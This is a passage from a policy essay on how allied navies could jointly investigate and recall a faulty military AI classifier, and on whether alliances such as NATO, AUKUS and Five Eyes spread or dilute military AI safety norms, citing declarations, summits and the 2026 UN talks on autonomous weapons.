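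Some targeting experts hope that more automation will reduce such errors. The Decoder reported that software could compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and send conflicts to a person. This seems worth doing if someone has the time and authority to act on the warnings. The same fault could persist through every monthly update of the hypothetical classifier. If A's archive still labels a ship's sound as a naval vessel after the ship has become a ferry, retraining on that archive will reinforce the old label.

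### An incident procedure for allies

A, B and C could build a procedure from these two cases and test it on the hypothetical attack on D's fishing vessel. The table lists the five steps and the closest arrangements allies already have.

| Step | What the three navies would do | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Report a suspected fault to the others within 24 hours | NATO standards for exchanging information on aircraft accidents |
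| Preserved logs | Freeze the sound, scores, settings and training records | Five Eyes advice on logs that AI agents can't alter, which is not binding |
| Access to the version | Let cleared investigators from all three navies run the exact model | Shared test reports and help with accident investigations under the trilateral F-35 testing agreement |
| Joint findings | Publish one account of the cause, with any disagreements | NATO's standard 3531 on investigating accidents with military aircraft |
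| Recall | Stop using every affected version, or explain why not | Coordinated inspections and flight suspensions for shared aircraft |

Governments designed none of these public precedents for a jointly trained model.

Suspicion of a fault should be enough to trigger a notice. If C waited until it was certain that the classifier had caused the attack, A's crews might fly for months with the same fault in their classifier. The notice would give the classifier's version, the waters where the attack happened and what appeared to have gone wrong.

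Investigators would then load the version from C's log and play the recording through it. They should get the same score of 0.86. A different score would suggest that C's aircraft had been running different weights, software or settings from those in its records. If the score matched, they would try earlier versions and search the training data for similar sounds, which should lead them to A's mislabelled trawlers.

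Investigating an accident depends on access to evidence, which allies do not always grant. In 2007 a British coroner adjourned an inquest into the death of a soldier in Iraq because the United States would not release a cockpit video from the American aircraft that had killed him. A newspaper then published the video. A, B and C should therefore agree in advance on a secure site, a list of cleared investigators and a deadline for handing over evidence.

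Officials should not control the timetable of an investigation into their own conduct. Cohen reported for CNN that within a week of the Minab strike, the first two stages of an American damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. Leaders then held off for months on ordering the third stage, a standard review of all the relevant intelligence. In the allied procedure, each stage could begin automatically unless all three governments agreed to postpone it.

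A recall is simpler for an aircraft part than for a model. After an F-35 crashed in South Carolina in September 2018, American and partner forces suspended flights to inspect a fuel tube in the engine, and mechanics could replace the suspect tubes. The hypothetical classifier has no separate part to replace, so the navies would have to recall every version whose training included the faulty labels. If the trawler recordings entered the training data in June, the navies could return to May's version. If the recordings had been there from the start, no clean version would exist, and human analysts would have to take over until A corrected the labels and the navies retrained the model.

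Each government would decide when to put the corrected version into service. Its testers should first run it on recordings of trawlers towing heavy gear, including some not used to train it.

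## Whether alliances spread or dilute safety norms

A safety norm is a shared expectation about testing, human control, security or lawful use of AI, whether or not it is legally binding. In the invented example, suppose C's testers get used to checking each new version of the classifier on trawler recordings, and later run similar checks on equipment that A and B had no part in. The alliance has then spread a safety norm. If B's navy drops a check because A never runs it, the alliance has diluted one. Both could easily happen in the same project.

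### What would count as evidence

A government can change its written policies, its requirements, its testing or the systems it fields without changing the other three.

| What changes | Sign that a norm is spreading | Sign that it is weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted text | An ally adopts a principle it did not have before | A later text softens or omits it |
| Binding rules | A ministry or parliament turns the principle into an order or a law | Officials repeal the rule or waive it routinely |
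| Test practice | Testers run checks they used to skip | Staff, budgets or trial time shrink while the rule stays |
| What forces field | A ministry holds back a system that failed | Systems enter service without the required evidence |

Most of the public evidence concerns text, because governments announce their principles but classify their test results. Text is also the easiest of the four to change.

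A weak common standard can raise or lower the average safety requirement across an alliance, depending on whether the stricter allies keep their own rules after they sign it. Suppose that A used to require 299 independent encounters with a submarine before it approved a sonar classifier, B required 100 and C required none, and that the most they can agree on is a minimum of 50. With no misses, 50 encounters support a failure rate below about 6%, compared with 1% under A's old rule, but C now has a requirement where it had none. If A and B keep their own rules, the average requirement rises from 133 encounters to about 150, but if both cut their trials to the minimum, it falls to 50.

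### How norms pass between allies, and how they weaken

A state that has something its allies want can attach conditions to it. State A could refuse to release the hypothetical classifier until State C agreed to report every false alarm, and State C would have to train people to write the reports. The American export exemption for AUKUS also comes with conditions, but its vetting spreads security habits rather than safety habits. The European Defence Fund's rule on human control is a better example of a safety condition.

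Common standards can spread a safety norm by making it cheaper to follow. Once two allies have written scoring software and defined what counts as a miss, a third saves money by using their work. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* proposes "responsibility by design" as a common baseline for NATO, which wants allied forces to work together, and the EU, which wants control over critical technology. With one baseline, a company could prepare its safety evidence once for both.

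Allies also learn from each other by working together, and they may be doing less of that. The German Marshall Fund (2026) argues that European efforts to build domestic defence industries discourage cooperation with the United States, and that the United States favours reindustrialisation and arms exports over joint development. An ally that buys a finished system usually learns less about how its makers tested it than one that helped build it.

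Dependence on a single supplier can weaken safety norms because the buyer can't easily switch if the supplier's testing gets worse. If ally B had the only suitable base model, ally C could complain about a missing test but would probably take the model anyway. Vague wording adopted to reach consensus adds to the problem because C could not point to a specific promise that B had broken.

Allies may also lower their standards to keep up, without anyone asking them to. In the invented example, A releases a version every month and C takes three months to approve one. If A's crews keep finding submarines that C's crews miss, C's admirals will want a shorter approval process. When President Biden told American security agencies to adopt AI faster, The Japan Times (2024) wrote that other countries were likely to worry about falling behind and that some allies were already struggling to keep up.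 This pressure on allies predates the Trump administration's policies, and it arose even though Biden's memorandum limited how agencies could use AI.

### From the Pentagon's principles to NATO's

The wording of three documents is the clearest evidence that alliances spread safety norms. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, which required its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO adopted its six principles 20 months later. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Vergun lists all ten of its measures in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

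| Subject | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Political Declaration, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle; existing law applies | A principle of its own, listed first | Compliance with international law, for example through legal reviews |
| Responsibility | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | The same phrase, plus "clear human responsibility" | "Appropriate care", plus oversight by senior officials |
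| Traceability | "Transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation | "Appropriately understandable and transparent" | "Transparent to and auditable by" a state's own defence personnel |
| Reliability | "Explicit, well-defined uses", tested throughout the system's life | "Explicit, well-defined use cases", tested throughout the system's life | "Explicit, well-defined uses", with "appropriate and rigorous" testing |
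| Control | Ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate | The same abilities, plus appropriate human-machine interaction | The same abilities, as examples of safeguards |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimise it | "Proactive steps" to minimise it | "Proactive steps" to minimise it |

NATO's drafters almost certainly worked from the American text, because two groups of officials would hardly arrive at "explicit, well-defined uses" and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" independently. The shared themes prove little. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, had adopted civilian AI principles in 2019 that already covered transparency, robustness and accountability, and the Pentagon and NATO could both have started from those.

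NATO also changed the Pentagon's principles, making lawfulness a separate principle and leaving out the word "auditable". That omission matters for AI models because an engineer can call a system "appropriately transparent" without keeping the records an auditor would need. The Political Declaration restored the word, but only for audits by a state's own personnel, so it would not entitle one state to inspect another's records. The declaration also uses NATO's phrase "proactive steps", which suggests that Washington took some of its wording from NATO.

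The declaration also has a safeguard that the two earlier texts lack. If a model keeps learning or updating, states should make sure that its critical safety features have not degraded. For the hypothetical classifier, this would mean checking after each monthly retraining that the model had kept its earlier skills.

### The AI Partnership for Defense and the Political Declaration

In September 2020 the United States also founded the AI Partnership for Defense, where allies could discuss these principles. It was meant to offer "values-based global leadership" on adopting military AI, a phrase quoted in ECFR's *Artificial divide*. The 13 founding members included Australia, Canada, South Korea and seven European states, among them Finland and Sweden, which were not yet in NATO. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined later. There is little public evidence of recent activity, and the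 partnership does not appear to have produced a common test or rule.

American officials probably had more than safety in mind when they promoted shared AI principles to allies. In January 2020, a few weeks before the Pentagon adopted its principles, the head of its AI centre, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, told reporters that ethical debates had "immobilized" some NATO allies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD AI Leader Wants Closer Collaboration With NATO*. Shared principles could help a hesitant government start buying military AI, so American officials may have promoted them partly to speed up adoption. That wouldn't make the principles less useful, but it would complicate any claim that they slowed adoption.

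The Political Declaration reached further. The United States launched it in The Hague in February 2023, and 47 states had endorsed it by that November, according to Vergun. The total had risen to 58 by late 2024. The declaration is not legally binding. Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's policy chief, said it would create a community in which states could exchange good practice, and the endorsing states did some work to build one another's capacity.

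That work may have lapsed. Michael Horowitz, who had managed AUKUS work at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University wrote about it in the past tense in February 2026. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, they propose that a different group of countries take it over. The United States does not seem to have withdrawn the declaration itself. If the meetings have stopped, the states that endorsed the declaration still have its ten measures but get less help carrying them out.

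### Steering allies away from American mistakes

In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a conference in Washington that NATO and Five Eyes allies lack the resources, experience and scale of the United States. The Guardian reported that Washington is working to steer them away from mistakes it made. AInauten, which reproduces the opening of the Guardian's report in *US allies lack resources to keep pace on AI*, noted that Stanley named no specific failures in his remarks. The kind of failure matters a great deal, because advice on a model that failed in the field would do much more for safety than advice on avoiding a badly written contract.

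His offer could spread good practice in a way no declaration can. An engineer who has seen a classifier fail in a warm sea can tell C's navy what to test, which it would otherwise learn from its own accident.

The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) warns that allies who learn from the United States how to build military AI will probably end up with the same systems and suppliers. The Pentagon has committed roughly $800 million to contracts with four AI companies, and no European defence ministry has an AI budget on that scale. But the article adds that Ukraine gets good results from cheap autonomous systems that it adapts every few weeks, and that a ministry with less money may find it easier to replace a supplier.

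The Pentagon may also have few people available to coach anyone on responsible use. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports from a GAO audit that the Pentagon's office for overseeing the responsible use of AI, which got that job in 2022, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. That was six years after the Pentagon wrote the principles that the office's staff are meant to apply and that NATO largely copied.

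### The Ankara summit and the British taskforce

NATO's leaders dealt with AI in one sentence of the declaration they issued in Ankara in July 2026. They said they were developing a shared "transatlantic warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". They did not mention responsible use, testing or the six principles.

This is weak evidence of dilution, because the declaration has only six short paragraphs and sets no conditions for using missiles or uncrewed systems either. It also does not repeal the principles, which NATO reaffirmed in 2024. The adjective is still revealing, because officials who wanted to signal care could have written "reliable" instead of "powerful". NATO's next revision of its AI strategy will be a better test, because it will have room to keep, tighten or drop each principle.

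Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce is a stronger case because its exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls change how a ministry works. The UK government's June 2026 launch announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, also commits it to "strict policies and assurance processes" and promises a new advisory group of technical, ethical and operational experts. On the same day, the defence secretary told the whole ministry to treat AI more urgently and remove barriers to "safe and responsible adoption".

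The government has not published a list of the taskforce's exemptions, so it is unclear whether they cover only slow purchasing rules or some safety checks as well. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, want Britain to add mandatory testing and be open about how it deploys AI. They warn that rapid investment could otherwise undermine the security it is supposed to provide. The ministry's policy, JSP 936, already requires evidence of safety, so they evidently doubt that an internal policy is enough.

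### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed the closing document that year, and about 60 endorsed the next one in Seoul in 2024. The United States backed both. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the document, and the United States and China were not among them, according to Digital Pakistan.

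The document's 20 principles are modest and unenforceable. They emphasise human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. The United States had already put most of this into its own Political Declaration, so its refusal looks more like a judgment about the forum than an objection to any particular safeguard. However, the German Marshall Fund does describe a real divergence over the role of AI in targeting and autonomous operations.

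Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the other signatures are missing because countries unsure of their future relationship with Washington find it hard to sign statements that a great power might oppose. If that is right, the United States weakened the summit without having to lobby anyone.

The count on the day overstated the fall, however. By July, Spain's list had grown to 45 states, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). It included 24 of NATO's 32 members, among them Britain, Canada, France and Germany. Australia had also signed, which left the United States as the only AUKUS partner that had not. The other NATO members missing from the list were Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

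New Zealand had not signed either, yet nine months later it was one of seven countries asking for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. A missing signature can mean opposition, or that a small foreign ministry had other priorities.

### The argument that Washington left the consensus

In November, the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) made the fullest case that alliances dilute safety norms. It argues that NATO's agreement on responsible AI depended on American leadership. European governments assumed that American policy would stay within that agreement, and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to follow it. ICDS cites NSPM-11 and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy as evidence that competition with China led the Trump administration to abandon many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy.

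The argument is convincing about priorities but less so about rules. A Pentagon strategy that treats slowness as more dangerous than imperfect alignment is hard to reconcile with the spirit of NATO's reliability principle. But NSPM-11 still requires reliable and controllable AI and holds commanders accountable for lawful use, and the United States has not renounced the NATO principles.

If a European ministry relied on American testing because it trusted American policy, it may never have written its own requirements into the contract. The test evidence for its equipment could then get worse even if the ministry's own rules stayed the same. The ministry could check by requesting the test records for the next version it receives and comparing them with those for an earlier one.

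ICDS researchers want European allies to be able to use military AI without the United States, and to speed up its "coherent and safe deployment". They describe a Europe that does not value speed for its own sake. That description fits Brussels better than the Baltic capitals, and Estonia, where ICDS is based, is among the allies that had not endorsed the A Coruña text.

### Whether the other allies kept their rules

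On paper, the larger European allies have kept their rules since American policy changed. Britain still has JSP 936, French ministers have not announced a retreat from their opposition to fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the European Defence Fund's rule on human control remains law. After the United States declined to endorse the A Coruña text, 24 of the 31 other allies endorsed it, which suggests that most of them do not simply follow American policy.

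The allies' earlier adoption of safety rules may owe less to the United States than it seems. JSP 936 grew out of Britain's own ethical principles, published in 2022, and British officials would probably have written something similar without NATO. France's ethics committee drew on a national debate about weapons. The copied phrases in NATO's principles are good evidence of American influence on NATO, but not of what each ally would have done alone.

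Countries can also weaken their rules for local reasons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 2025 and early 2026 because of the threat from Russia, and the United States didn't need to persuade them. Of the five, only Finland is on the A Coruña list of signatories. It has the longest border with Russia of any NATO member, so fear of Russia doesn't fully explain who signed.

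The war in Ukraine has probably influenced European thinking about military AI more than any American document. British ministers cite it as a reason for urgency, and Britain has made a separate agreement with Ukraine for battlefield data. Washington's influence therefore does not explain every acceleration since 2025.

There is much less evidence on practice. Oliverio's report on the unfilled American posts and the cuts to the Pentagon's test office both suggest that the United States' capacity to check AI has fallen behind its written commitments. Governments rarely publish comparable staffing figures for European ministries. Some of these ministries may have strict rules and even fewer people to apply them.

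### The case for speed

People who want faster adoption generally argue that a force without good AI may lose a war, or lose more people in winning one, and that a safety process is incomplete if it covers only the risk of unsafe weapons.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that the Pentagon is stuck in experiments even where AI has proven results, sometimes because of worries about military use, while China subsidises its companies and steals foreign designs. The Trump administration is also concerned about falling behind. According to the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation*, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI to stay ahead, but also recommends a virtual proving ground for testing.

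In his letter to the British ministry, Defence Secretary John Healey wrote that AI capabilities were doubling every four months and that in Ukraine the advantage had gone to the forces that adopted technology fastest, GovConExec reported. At that rate, a navy that takes a year to approve a model fields one three doublings behind. A doubling on general tasks is a poor guide to how well a narrow classifier detects submarines by sound, but it matters for planning tools built on commercial models.

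There is also a safety argument for fielding systems early. Crews find faults that testers did not anticipate, and a force that uses a simple version in a low-risk role will learn its weaknesses before needing the system in combat. Adversaries are also fielding systems early. Cole and Wilkinson cite reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, apparently the first documented deaths of this kind in the war.

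How far speed conflicts with safety depends on which steps take the most time. Suppose C needs 12 months to agree a contract for the hypothetical classifier, four months to approve its computer security and one month to test it at sea. Halving the first two would save eight months, while skipping the trial would save one. If most military delays look like this, ministries can move much faster without testing less, and the British exemptions could be a good idea. Frequent updates change this, because C signs the contract once but should test every version. If the model changes monthly, a month of testing is the main obstacle, and commanders will press for less of it.

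The danger of this pressure shows in reports that officials ignored warnings about old data before the Minab school strike, even though an analyst might have needed only an hour to recheck the data.

### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

Allies disagreed openly in Geneva in November 2026, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met to decide how to handle autonomous weapons. The convention is a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November its members agreed to work out rules within two years, but they did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding.

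Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Norway had also helped to lead the campaign for negotiations, a Geneva advocacy group told The Express Tribune (2026). Belgium and Norway, both NATO members, and New Zealand, a Five Eyes country, were therefore pushing for a step that their most powerful ally resisted. Türkiye was more guarded. At the expert talks in September, its delegate said it would join the consensus only on a stated understanding of the draft elements, according to a United Nations transcript.

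The allies' positions had been closer three years earlier. In 2023 a UN committee approved a resolution on the urgent need to address autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, according to United Nations records. No NATO member voted against it, and Türkiye was the only one to abstain. That resolution asked for views and a report, so it was easier to support than a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records that the vote in the General Assembly was still 164 to 6 in December 2025. By then the sponsors were asking for more. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* describes the 2025 resolution as a call to complete the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations.

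The Geneva outcome also shows how consensus can weaken a text. Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision. Diplomats spent hours overnight on a few words, and Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already forced them to cancel some formal meetings. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing" but said it "could have been much worse". Both descriptions are fair, since the talks now have a deadline for producing rules but no promise that they will be legally binding.

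Some observers and former officers want willing states to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country could stop them. Most NATO members joined the ban on anti-personnel mines that way in the 1990s, without the United States. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States would create a new legal difference between allies who share models. The treaty would probably not cover the hypothetical classifier as long as a crew approves every attack. But if A put the same weights into an undersea drone that could fire by itself, A might be free to use the drone, while B, as a party to the treaty, would have to decide whether it could lawfully keep supplying the base model.
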